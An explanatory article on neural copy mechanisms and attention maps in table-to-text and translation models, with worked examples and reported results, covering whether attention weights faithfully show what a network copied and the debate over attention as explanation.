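# Attention maps as evidence of what a neural copy mechanism copies

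## How copying decoders work and how attention maps are drawn

Attention is a component of many neural networks that write text. Each time the network produces a word, attention gives every part of the input a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much that part contributes to the computation. An attention map is a heat map of these numbers. Some networks also have a copy mechanism, which can give probability directly to words in the input, so that a surname or a date can pass unchanged from a table into a sentence. Because several designs also use the attention numbers for copying, researchers often treat the map as a record of copying and take the brightest square to mark the source of the output word. Whether the map supports that reading depends on how the network computes its output, which differs between designs.

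### From the input to the next word

In these networks, an encoder converts the input into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder then uses the vectors to produce the output in a series of decoding steps, one word or word piece per step. A cell is any input position that the decoder can attend to or copy, such as a table entry or a word in a sentence to be translated.

Early encoder-decoder networks encoded the whole input as a single fixed-length vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this hurt performance on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, they had the decoder build a new summary of the input at every step instead.

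Take an input with n cells. The encoder produces a vector hᵢ for each cell i. The decoder has a vector of its own, the state sₜ, which changes at each step t and carries information about the output so far. A small network compares the state with each cell and produces an attention score. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, a paper on summarising news articles, write the score as

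eₜᵢ = v · tanh(Wₕhᵢ + Wₛsₜ + b)

where the matrices Wₕ and Wₛ and the vectors v and b are numbers that the network learns in training, and tanh is a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax then turns the n scores into attention weights:

αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / [exp(eₜ₁) + … + exp(eₜₙ)]

The weight αₜᵢ is the share of attention that cell i receives at step t. All the weights are positive and they sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying each cell's vector by its weight and adding up the results gives the context vector:

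cₜ = αₜ₁h₁ + … + αₜₙhₙ

The decoder combines cₜ with its state, passes both through further layers, and applies a second softmax, which gives each word w in a fixed vocabulary a probability P_vocab(w).

The formulas affect how a map can be read. The decoder computes the weights from its state before it chooses a word, so a map shows one input to that choice, not a record of how it was made. Nor does hᵢ necessarily represent cell i alone. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the sentence in both directions, so each vector contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words near position i. And because the ordinary softmax makes the weights sum to 1, the decoder must attend to something even when the next word needs nothing from the input, so even a word like "the" will have a brightest cell. *Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) changed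 this in a model that describes tables. It added a constant 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than 1 and so allows the model to attend to nothing.

### Why designers added copying

Attention alone does not let a decoder write a word outside its vocabulary, such as an unusual surname, even when the attention falls squarely on that word in the source. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the 30,000 most frequent words of each language and replaced every other word with a single placeholder. One version of their network scored 26.75 on the whole test set on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and 34.16 on the sentences that had no unknown words. The placeholder may not account for the whole gap, because sentences with rare words may also be harder in other ways.

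*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) separates two problems. The network cannot produce a word outside its vocabulary, and it may learn a poor representation of a word that is in the vocabulary but rare in the training data. Enlarging the vocabulary eases the first problem but adds more poorly learned words, and in practice it may not help at all. When See and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of a summariser that had no copy mechanism from 50,000 to 150,000 words, its score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, fell from 31.33 to 30.49. One of its summaries replaced "thwart", which was in the vocabulary, with "destabilize", and so described an administration confident that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy".

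The rare-word problem affects names and numbers most, because each one is infrequent and tends to be what the sentence is about. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) describes an early fix, a post-processing step that looked up each unknown word in a dictionary, or copied the source word unchanged if it found no translation. Gulcehre and colleagues moved the copying inside the network. In their synthetic test, the task was to find the least frequent word in a sequence of seven, drawn from a vocabulary of 600. A network that had to generate its answer from the full vocabulary was wrong 48.2% of the time. The error fell to 17.4% when the network could instead point to a word's position in the sequence if it was one of the 60 rarest in the vocabulary.

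### Three designs for copying

The pointer network only copies. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, built it for problems whose answer is a list of input positions, such as finding which points in a scatter form its outer boundary. They had noticed that the attention in an ordinary network was already "pointing" at the right answer. They therefore removed the context vector and the vocabulary and made the attention weights the output, so that the probability of choosing cell i at step t is αₜᵢ. With 50 points, the pointer network found exactly the right boundary in 72.6% of cases, against 38.9% for the ordinary network with attention. A map of a pointer network's weights is a picture of its output probabilities, so there is little room to dispute what it shows. But the network cannot write "acted" unless "acted" is in the input, which makes it useless for turning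 a table into a sentence.

The pointer-generator of See and colleagues keeps the vocabulary and adds the pointer to it. At every step the network computes a copy gate g, a learned number between 0 and 1, and mixes the two sources of words:

P(w) = g × (sum of the weights on cells containing w) + (1 − g) × P_vocab(w)

If w is outside the vocabulary, P_vocab(w) is zero and only the copy term remains. If w is nowhere in the input, only the vocabulary term remains. The paper itself works with the generation probability p_gen, which is the same gate counted from the other end: p_gen = 1 − g. The network computes it from the context vector, the decoder state and the previous word xₜ,

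p_gen = σ(w_c · cₜ + w_s · sₜ + w_x · xₜ + b′)

where w_c, w_s, w_x and b′ are again learned, and σ (the sigmoid) squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

The copy term reuses the attention weights unchanged, so the copy mechanism adds only 1,153 learned parameters, all in the gate, to a network of about 21.5 million. See and colleagues argue that attention and copying serve such similar purposes that one set of weights is enough. The habit of reading an attention map as a copy map fits this design well, because the numbers on the map enter the copy probability.

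The network from Gulcehre's group separates the two sources more sharply. It has a switch much like the gate, but it picks either the vocabulary word or the input location with the highest probability instead of adding the two terms together. The output therefore shows whether the network pointed. However, the training data must specify when to point, which the pointer-generator learns without labels.

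CopyNet, the model of Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, computes attention weights and copy scores separately. Its attention weights do the usual job of building the context vector. For copying, it gives the word xⱼ in cell j a score of its own,

ψ_c(xⱼ) = tanh(hⱼᵀW_c) sₜ

with its own learned matrix W_c (the raised T marks a transposed vector). Every vocabulary word gets a generation score ψ_g(w), and a single softmax covers all the scores of both kinds. For a word that is in the vocabulary,

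P(w) = [exp ψ_g(w) + sum of exp ψ_c(xⱼ) over cells j containing w] / Z

where Z is the total of the exponentials over all vocabulary words and all cells. There is no explicit gate. One can still recover the overall share of copying at a step by adding up the exponentials of the copy scores and dividing by Z.

A map of CopyNet's attention therefore doesn't show its copy distribution. The two may resemble each other, but the formulas don't require it. Gu and colleagues seem to have known this, because the heat map in their paper plots the activations of the copy mode and not the attention. When a heat map in a paper with a copy mechanism is captioned "attention", the reader has to check which of the two it shows. Tian and colleagues make this easy in their general formula for copying by writing α for the context vector's weights and β for the copy term's weights.

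Designers have little performance reason to prefer one way of mixing over another, but the choice matters a good deal to someone interpreting the model. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained small language models that were identical except for how they combined a pointer with the vocabulary. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 16.34 without a pointer, 15.94 with a pointer and a separate gate, and 15.88 with a pointer and a CopyNet-style shared softmax. The pointer had its own learned weights in both cases, so the experiment does not test the reuse of attention weights.

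Pointers of this sort largely fell out of use once the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, became dominant, since its attention can already retrieve any earlier word. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* that current language models still make frequent errors when they have to reproduce a long passage exactly. Godey and Artzi bring the pointer back as a separate "copy-paste head" next to the usual output layer. Its weights are a copy distribution by design, distinct from all the other attention in the model. *CoCoLex* (2025), a method for generating legal text, adds copying only when the model is producing output. It compares the model's current internal state with the stored state of each word in the context and turns the similarities into copy probabilities, so the copy distribution does not come from the attention weights. *Automating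 Comment Generation for Smart Contract from Bytecode* (2025) describes a system that writes comments for blockchain programs and keeps the older gate over attention weights. When the system would otherwise output a placeholder for an unknown word, it copies the input word with the highest attention, so the brightest cell in the attention map for that word is the source by construction.

### Reading an attention map

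In this example, a pointer-generator turns a table row with three cells, "abe forsythe", "ned kelly" and "2003", into the sentence "abe forsythe acted as ned kelly in 2003". The cells come from an example in *Table-to-Text* (Bao, Tang and colleagues, 2018), whose model treats a whole cell as one word. The weights below are hypothetical. Each column is a decoding step, and its weights sum to 1.

| | abe forsythe | acted | as | ned kelly | in | 2003 |
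|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "abe forsythe" | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Weight on "ned kelly" | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Weight on "2003" | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Copy gate g | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

An attention map is the first three rows with colours in place of numbers. It normally leaves out the gate. Conventions vary, and it pays to look at the caption first. Bao and colleagues put the cells on the vertical axis and the output words on the horizontal one, with darker squares for higher weights. The early maps of Bahdanau's group have the input along the horizontal axis, and white stands for a weight of 1. (A "bright" cell, in the usual way of speaking, is one with a high weight, whatever its colour in print.)

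At the step for "abe forsythe", the map has one bright square, with a weight of 0.90, and the copy gate is at 0.95. If the name is outside the vocabulary, its probability is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.855. The next step also has a bright square, with a weight of 0.75 on "ned kelly", but the gate is at 0.05, so copying "ned kelly" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.04. If the vocabulary softmax gives "acted" a probability of 0.60, its total is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, which makes it the more likely output. At the last step, the gate and the attention weight on "2003" are both 0.95. If "2003" is also in the vocabulary, with P_vocab = 0.40, its probability is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.92, nearly all of it from the copy term.

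The attention weights thus affect the output in two ways. On the copy route, a cell's weight adds directly to the probability of the word in that cell. On the generation route, the weight sets how much of the cell's vector goes into the context vector, which then influences the choice among vocabulary words. This can favour a word that is not in the input. See and colleagues give the example of a summariser that attends to "victorious" and "win" to produce "beat". Similarly, when the network of Bahdanau and colleagues translated "the man" as "l' homme", it attended to both English words while producing "l'". The weight on "man" helped it choose the form of the French article, which depends on the noun after it, even though "man" was not being copied.

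The two paths interact. In the pointer-generator, the context vector also feeds the gate, so a change in the attention weights can alter how much the network copies as well as what it copies. Such a change can also affect later steps. See and colleagues feed a running total of past weights back into the attention scores to discourage repetition, and in Bao's model each step's attention depends partly on the previous step's.

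The description so far assumes one set of attention weights per step, but a transformer has many. The model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) runs eight attention units, or heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own attention weights. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector at every position it can attend to, and turns the results into weights with a softmax. It then multiplies a third vector at each position, the value vector, by that position's weight and outputs the sum. A position with a high weight may therefore contribute almost nothing if its value vector is very short. The original decoder has six layers, each with eight heads that attend to the input, so a single decoding step produces 48 maps over the input. Any one picture shows either a selection from these maps or an average over them.

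### What a bright cell might mean

A reader may draw any of three separate conclusions from a bright square on an attention map: that the network copied this word, that the word came from this cell, or that the output depended on this weight. People often assert all three together, but each needs its own evidence.

Whether the network copied the word depends on the gate and on P_vocab, and the attention map shows neither. In the example, the copy route supplies about 98% of the probability of "2003" (0.9025 out of 0.9225). If the gate were lowered to 0.20 and P_vocab for "2003" raised to 0.70, with the attention weights unchanged, the copy route would supply 0.19 and the generation route 0.56. Copying would then account for about a quarter of the total, but the map would be the same. The example also suggests that copying is often a matter of degree in this design, because the network adds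 the two terms together instead of selecting one.

An attention map can show which cell a word was copied from only if it displays the weights that do the copying. This is true of the pointer-generator's map but not of a map of CopyNet's attention. The highlighted cell must also contain the word. "Ned kelly" is the brightest cell at the step for "acted" but cannot be its source, since the cell does not contain "acted". Repeated words cause a subtler problem. If "2003" stood in two cells of the row, the copy term would add their weights, so a split of 0.50 and 0.45 would give the same copy probability as 0.95 and 0. The formula then does not clearly identify either cell as the source. See and colleagues say that their model often copies a word while attending to several occurrences of it.

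The output depended on the weight if changing the weight would have changed the output. For the copy route alone, one can calculate this by hand. Moving 0.30 of the weight from "2003" to "ned kelly" at the last step, with everything else held fixed, lowers the probability of "2003" from 0.92 to 0.64 and raises that of copying "ned kelly" to 0.31. The probability depended quite strongly on the weight, but the most likely word is still "2003", so a claim of dependence has to specify whether it concerns the probability or the word. In a real network, the same shift also changes the context vector, and with it the vocabulary probabilities and the gate. The layers in between are nonlinear, and one can't predict their output from the map. Finding out whether the output depends on the weights therefore requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the weights and checking whether the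 output changes.

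## The case that the map shows what was copied

In a pointer-generator, each attention weight on the copy route is a term in the output probability, so its effect through that route is known without an experiment. A map of the model's attention therefore shows part of the output calculation. This is the best argument for reading attention maps as records of copying.

### What the formula guarantees

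Suppose the decoder outputs a word w that is outside the vocabulary and stands in exactly one cell, i. The vocabulary term is then zero, which leaves

P(w) = g × αₜᵢ

The gate is at most 1, so the attention weight on cell i is at least the probability of the word. If the network gives a rare surname a probability of 0.60, at least 0.60 of the attention is on the cell with that surname.

If the decoder always outputs the most probable word, the source of a copied rare word is always the brightest cell at its step, or ties for brightest. The word in any other cell j has a probability of at least g × αₜⱼ, because the vocabulary term can only add to this amount. If cell j had a higher weight than cell i, its word would be more probable than w, and the decoder would have output that word instead.

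Training also pushes attention toward the cell that holds the copied word, without anyone having to label the source cells. It reduces the loss −log P(w) for each word w of a human-written sentence. For a rare name, the loss is −log g − log αₜᵢ, so the network can reduce it only by opening the gate g or by increasing the attention weight αₜᵢ on the cell with the name. Without a copy mechanism, training affects the attention weights only through the context vector and the layers after it, so the loss may fall without any change in where attention goes.

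The guarantee has three exceptions. A word in the vocabulary can be chosen because P_vocab gives it a high probability, even if its cell gets little attention. If a word appears in two cells with weights of 0.30 each, its copy term is larger than that of a word in a single cell with 0.40, even though the 0.40 cell is the brightest on the map. Many decoders also use beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at each step and chooses among whole sentences at the end, so the word they output need not have been the most probable one at its step.

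The argument also requires that the copy term use the weights on the map. *Sketch and Refine* (2021) describes a table-to-text system whose first stage picks words from the table to form a skeleton of the description. The probability of each word is only the sum of the attention weights on the cells containing it, with no gate and no vocabulary. The transformer in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) has both a gate and a vocabulary, and it takes its copy distribution from the attention between decoder and encoder. But a transformer has many attention heads, and the argument covers only the weights that enter the copy term.

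It does not carry over to the model in *Order-Planning Neural Text Generation From Structured Data* (2017), which computes copy scores separately from attention, as CopyNet does. This model also adds a word's copy score to its vocabulary score before the softmax:

P(w) ∝ exp[s_vocab(w) + s_copy(w)] = exp s_vocab(w) × exp s_copy(w)

The two influences multiply, so one can't divide the word's probability into a copied share and a generated share, as one can with the pointer-generator. Language models without a copy mechanism have no such formula, but researchers still use their attention maps to find sources. The method in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) attributes an answer to the passage that receives the most attention from a single head.

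Tian and colleagues turned the by-construction argument into a number. Their attention score A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the context vector, as opposed to the decoder's own state, shapes the next word. When their model can also copy, the score becomes

(1 − g) × A + g

so whatever passes through the copy route counts as fully supported by the source. With A = 0.30 and a gate of 0.95, the score is 0.965. On biographies generated from Wikipedia tables, they report attention scores of about 0.6 to 0.9 for words that the table supports and 0.2 to 0.5 for other words. The lower range, though, covers both harmless template words such as "born" and invented facts. To tell these apart, Tian and colleagues had to add the word's probability under a language model that does not see the table.

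### How Table2Seq describes a row

The best illustration of this case is an attention map from Table2Seq, which Bao and colleagues built to describe a table row in one sentence. Table2Seq is a small recurrent network from 2018 with one set of attention weights per step, and its results are evidence about networks of that kind.

For training and testing, the team collected WIKITABLETEXT, a set of 13,318 sentences about rows from 4,962 Wikipedia tables. Annotators had to mention at least two cells in each sentence and could not look anything up on the web. The sentences should therefore contain little that is not in the table, which makes the set useful for studying copying.

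The encoder turns each column of the chosen row into a vector. It joins a learned vector for the cell's content, eᵢ, to one for the column header, aᵢ, and passes the pair through one layer:

hᵢ = tanh(W[eᵢ; aᵢ] + b)

The table's caption becomes an extra cell with a made-up header. The decoder starts from s₀, the average of all the column vectors, so swapping two columns makes no difference.

This simple encoder makes the map easier to interpret. Unlike the vectors in Bahdanau et al.'s translation network, hᵢ depends only on column i's content and header. A bright square for "ned kelly" therefore can't reflect information about the year or the film carried over from the next column.

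The decoder's attention takes account of its own previous step. The score of column i depends on the decoder state sₜ, on hᵢ and on the previous context vector:

αₜᵢ ∝ exp z(sₜ, hᵢ, cₜ₋₁)

where z is a learned nonlinear function. A sentence seldom uses the same cell twice, and Bao and colleagues wanted the model to remember which columns it had already used. It works imperfectly. One output reads "earl w. bascom won the grand marshal in the grand marshal in 1984". The formula passes on only the last context vector, so any memory of older steps has to survive in the decoder state, which may be why the model could return to a cell a few words later.

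The copy gate is

gₜ = σ(W_g[yₜ₋₁; sₜ; cₜ; s₀; lₜ₋₁] + b_g)

where yₜ₋₁ is the previous word, represented as a vector, and lₜ₋₁ represents the header of the column that the previous word came from, or a special symbol if it did not come from the table. The model then mixes the two routes much as the pointer-generator does.

The basic model can copy only cells and the caption. An extended version, Table2Seq++, can also copy column headers. For a row whose header was "capacity", the basic model produced an unknown-word placeholder where Table2Seq++ produced "capacity".

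### The map for "abe forsythe"

The published map is for the sentence "abe forsythe acted as ned kelly in the ned in 2003". The human reference has "movie ned" in place of "the ned". Since each cell counts as one word, the sentence takes nine decoding steps. Four of its words appear in the table: "abe forsythe" at step 1, "ned kelly" at step 4, the film title "ned" at step 7 and "2003" at step 9. Bao and colleagues report that at each of these steps, the cell containing the word had the highest probability of being copied.

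The map shows the attention weights without the gate. The gate multiplies every cell in a step by the same number, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking within a step, but it does affect comparisons between steps. For example, "Ned kelly" also had a high weight at step 2, where the model generated "acted" from its vocabulary.

Four matches out of four are weaker evidence than they seem, because the formula nearly forces some of them. When the version of the model without copying described the same row, it put a placeholder before "played in" and another before "in 2003", so the names were probably outside the vocabulary. A name outside the vocabulary can be chosen only if its cell is the brightest, so the matches for the names illustrate the formula more than they test it. The only exception could come from beam search, which Table2Seq used with five partial sentences at a time.

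"2003" is different, because the version without copying generated it from the vocabulary. The formula didn't require the "2003" cell to be the brightest at step 9, so the match there is a real observation about what the network learned. But the network could also have generated the word from the vocabulary at that step instead of copying it.

The map is also a single example that the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how often the brightest cell matches the output word. To measure that, they would have had to find every output word in the test set that also appears in the table and count how often its cell was the brightest. The most informative cases would be words in the vocabulary and words that occur in more than one cell, because the formula doesn't determine their source.

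### What the scores with and without copying support

Bao and colleagues report BLEU-4 scores for whole test sets. BLEU-4 measures what proportion of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in a human-written reference, combines the four proportions into one score from 0 to 100, and penalises outputs that are too short. A missing name lowers the score because it breaks up every run that would have included it. In the "abe forsythe" example, the output with copying shares a seven-word run of table-words and ordinary words with the reference, from "abe" to "in". The longest run that the output without copying shares with the reference is "in 2003".

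The team removed the copy mechanism and compared scores on three datasets. WIKIBIO pairs the fact box of each Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. In SIMPLEQUESTIONS, the task is to write a question based on a single fact from a database.

| Test set | BLEU-4 with copying | BLEU-4 without copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIKITABLETEXT | 37.90 | 5.41 | 32.49 |
| WIKIBIO | 40.26 | 36.88 | 3.38 |
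| SIMPLEQUESTIONS | 38.85 | 14.70 | 24.15 |

On WIKITABLETEXT, copying mattered more than any other part the team removed. Removing the caption reduced the score to 27.06, and each of the other removals lowered it by less than two points. The network without copying still had attention, so the result measures the effect of copying rather than of attention in general.

Bao and colleagues attribute the small difference on WIKIBIO to sentence length. Its sentences average 26.1 words, against 13.9 on WIKITABLETEXT, so each rare word counts for less. Another likely reason is that they split every WIKIBIO cell into single words, and "george" is far more likely to be in a vocabulary than a full name treated as one word. If so, the network without copying could often generate a name from its vocabulary, and map readers could not assume that a word found in both the table and the output was copied.

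BLEU is also a poor guide on WIKIBIO. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) found that 62% of the dataset's references contain information that is not in the table, and that BLEU tracks human judgements poorly in such cases. In one of their examples, a description that puts a drummer in the wrong band scores 0.79 out of 1, while a correct one that mentions the drummer's home city scores 0.73, because the wrong description shares more words with the reference.

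Dhingra and colleagues' human evaluation suggests that copying helps more on WIKIBIO than the 3.38-point difference in BLEU indicates. Crowd workers chose between pairs of descriptions, and the team converted their choices into a score for each system. A pointer-generator scored 0.40, a network with attention but no copying scored −0.12, and the human-written references scored 0.20. The references probably scored below the pointer-generator because workers had to mark down any information missing from the table, even if it was true. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, since the team tried several search settings for the pointer-generator and only one for the other network.

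In another baseline, Bao and colleagues took a model without copying and replaced each placeholder in its output with a randomly chosen cell from the table. This scored 12.01 on WIKITABLETEXT, more than double the 5.41 without any copying but far below the copying model's 37.90, which suggests that inserting table words at random is not enough. The tables have about four columns on average, so a random pick is sometimes right, and this probably accounts for part of the gain. The random baseline and the copying model also differ in how they were built and trained, so the gap of nearly 26 points reflects more than the choice of cell. A closer test of the map would have filled each placeholder with the cell that the same model attended to most.

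SIMPLEQUESTIONS provides weaker evidence on this point because each fact becomes a row of just two cells, so a model has little opportunity to pick the wrong one. The large difference on that dataset shows that the questions need names from the database, but it is little evidence that attention is good at finding them.

Together with the formula, these scores indirectly support the map, though none of them measures whether it is right. Table2Seq can write a name outside its vocabulary only through the copy term, and the copy term is large only if attention is on the cell with that name. If much of the 32-point difference on WIKITABLETEXT comes from such names, as the placeholders suggest, then attention must have been on the right cells in many test sentences, not just the published one.

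### A wrong copy

The formula applies equally to mistakes. Bao and colleagues examined 100 validation examples by hand and found sentences with a cell from the wrong column. For one row about a sporting contest, the reference was "the winner of freedom cup in 2011 was new zealand", but Table2Seq wrote "new zealand was the winner of 1-1 in 2011". It had copied "1-1" from a column headed "Matched_Won" when it needed "freedom cup" from the caption. Bao and colleagues attributed this to the model's poor understanding of what the columns mean.

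They don't print a map for this sentence, but one would help narrow down the fault, especially with the gate value beside it. If "1-1" had a weight of 0.85 and the gate was near 1, the fault would lie in the attention scores, and a developer would look at how the model represents that column. Weights of 0.45 on "1-1" and 0.40 on "freedom cup" would suggest a near miss, which a little more training data might fix. If "freedom cup" had the highest weight and "1-1" came out anyway, the model must have generated it from the vocabulary, and the developer should look at the gate and the generation route.

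The header is a plausible reason that attention went to "Matched_Won", although a map could show only where attention went. Table2Seq replaces any header it did not see in training with one shared symbol, which leaves the cell's content as the only clue to what the column is about. Its BLEU score fell as the number of unseen headers in a table rose, but this evidence is weak because 97.4% of the test examples had no unseen headers.

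A map of this error would probably look as tidy as the one for "abe forsythe", with a single dark square in the column for "1-1". This supports the copy reading, because the map is meant to show what the network copied, even when it should have copied something else. A sharp map isn't meant to show whether the sentence is correct.

### Word-level and field-level attention

The practice of reading sources off a map was not confined to models with a copy gate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Table-to-text Generation by Structure-aware Seq2seq Learning*, generated biographies from WIKIBIO with two kinds of attention. Word-level attention compares the decoder state with the encoder's vector for each word in the table. Field-level attention compares it with a description of where the word stands: the name of its field, such as "birthplace" or "nationality", and its position counted from both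 ends of that field. For each word i, the model multiplies the two weights and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

γₜᵢ = αₜᵢβₜᵢ / [αₜ₁βₜ₁ + … + αₜₙβₜₙ]

where α is the word-level weight and β the field-level weight. The combined weights γ form the context vector.

One example is the biography of the film director Frédéric Fonteyne, whose table contains "belgium" twice in a row, first as the end of the birthplace and then as the nationality. While the model wrote "a belgian film director", word-level attention was highest on the birthplace, but field-level attention and the combined weights were both highest on the nationality. This can happen with, for example, invented word-level weights of 0.50 for the birthplace and 0.20 for the nationality, and field-level weights of 0.10 and 0.50. The products are 0.05 and 0.10. If the products for all the other words add up to 0.05, normalizing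 gives combined weights of 0.25 and 0.50, so the brightest cell moves from the birthplace to the nationality.

A researcher who printed only the word-level map would have named the birthplace as the source, while one who printed the combined map would have named the nationality. The combined map is better evidence because the model uses its weights to form the context vector. But even the combined map can't show what was copied here, because the model copied nothing. The table contains "belgium" and the sentence contains "belgian", so the model generated the word from its vocabulary.

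Liu and colleagues used attention for copying only when the model output a placeholder, which they then replaced with the table word that had the highest combined weight, much like the comment generator in *Automating Comment Generation for Smart Contract from Bytecode*. For every other word the model output, the combined map shows only how much each table word contributed to the context vector.

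Liu and colleagues call the word-level focus on the birthplace improper. A human reader would agree, since "belgian" describes nationality, but this is a judgement about what the source ought to be. Tests against word alignments make such judgements more systematic. It is unclear whether focusing on the birthplace rather than the nationality changed how the network behaved. Its encoder reads the table word by word and carries information forward, so the vector for the second "belgium" also reflects the first.

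Adding the dual attention raised BLEU from 43.74 to 44.89, so information about fields seems to help the model write better descriptions. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the fields in the training and test tables. Their full model lost 0.61 points, while a plain encoder-decoder with word-level attention lost 2.02. The full model also has a different encoder, which adds field information to each word's vector, so the smaller loss can't be attributed to the dual attention alone.

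## The case that attention weights do not explain outputs

Most networks with attention have no copy term, so one can't read a weight's contribution to the output directly from a formula. In 2019 several groups tested whether the weights in such networks explain their outputs, and the first results were discouraging. The tests mostly used classifiers, which read a text and choose a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A classifier makes one decision per text, so it has a single weight αᵢ for each word i instead of a new set of weights at every decoding step.

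Much of the argument depends on what counts as an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An attention map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the network used the word.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that a very different set of weights should produce a different output. If two contradictory maps fit the same output, a reader has no grounds for attributing that output to the words highlighted in one of them.

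Jain and Wallace trained networks on seven two-way classification tasks, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and on four question-answering tasks, one based on CNN news articles and three on the short artificial stories of a dataset called bAbI. The last task, SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main encoder was recurrent and read the text in both directions, so each word's vector could carry information from the whole text. They compared it with an "averaging" encoder that processes each word separately.

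One of their measures of importance was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output when a word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order.

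| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
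| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The ranges cover the different labels within a task. With the recurrent encoder, attention agreed only weakly with either measure. It agreed much better with the averaging encoder, which suggests that the problem comes more from the encoder's processing before attention than from attention itself. The averaging encoder was about as accurate as the recurrent one on classification but markedly worse at answering questions.

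Kendall's τ is a harsh test for an attention map because it counts every pair of words. In a CNN article of 761 words, the order of hundreds of irrelevant words can outweigh the order of the few that matter. That order doesn't matter to someone who looks only at the brightest square. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem and allowed that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words. But noise from the irrelevant words can't easily account for the whole result, because on every task except SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

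### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights but left the trained network and its word vectors unchanged. First they shuffled the weights among the words of a text 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the network put high attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability of "positive". Shuffling changed that output by a median of 0.006.

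Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found weights that were higher for "was" than for "waste" and still produced an output of 0.01. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. Many texts in their datasets had adversarial weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum. The clearest exception was the Diabetes task, in which the network predicts whether a discharge summary belongs to a diabetic patient. When the network had found evidence of diabetes, moving its attention to other words did change the prediction, probably because a handful of words indicate the diagnosis.

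Some simple algebra shows why such weights are easy to find. The last layer of these two-way classifiers turns the weighted sum of the word vectors into a single score. Because the weights sum to 1, one can write the score as

score = α₁ℓ₁ + … + αₙℓₙ

where ℓᵢ is the score that the network would give if all its attention were on word i. Any weights with the same total give the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to choose and only two equations to satisfy, one for the score and one to make the weights sum to 1. The weights must also be positive, but that still leaves a great deal of freedom.

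Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how freely Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights. A trained network computes these weights with parameters learned together with all its other layers, and Jain and Wallace had cut that link. Jain and Wallace had also searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any single network would produce the adversarial maps across a whole dataset. They had conceded that such weights might be unlikely under the attention component.

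How much this objection matters depends on the question. Jain and Wallace's experiment tests whether a given network's output depends on its attention weights much better than it tests whether a network could have learned the same predictions with a different map. The first question requires overriding the weights, so it is not a flaw that the network would not have produced the new ones itself, although very unnatural weights may push it into states that never occurred in training. The second question requires training another network.

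Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the requirement itself. They argued that attention offers an explanation, but not the only one, so a second map that fits the same output doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this and answered that a model with several good explanations ought to highlight them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that alternative maps are a problem for anyone who wants a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, but denied that they are a problem for plausible explanations. Plausibility is too low a standard for a copy map, because its reader wants to know which cell the word actually came from.

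### Training the alternatives

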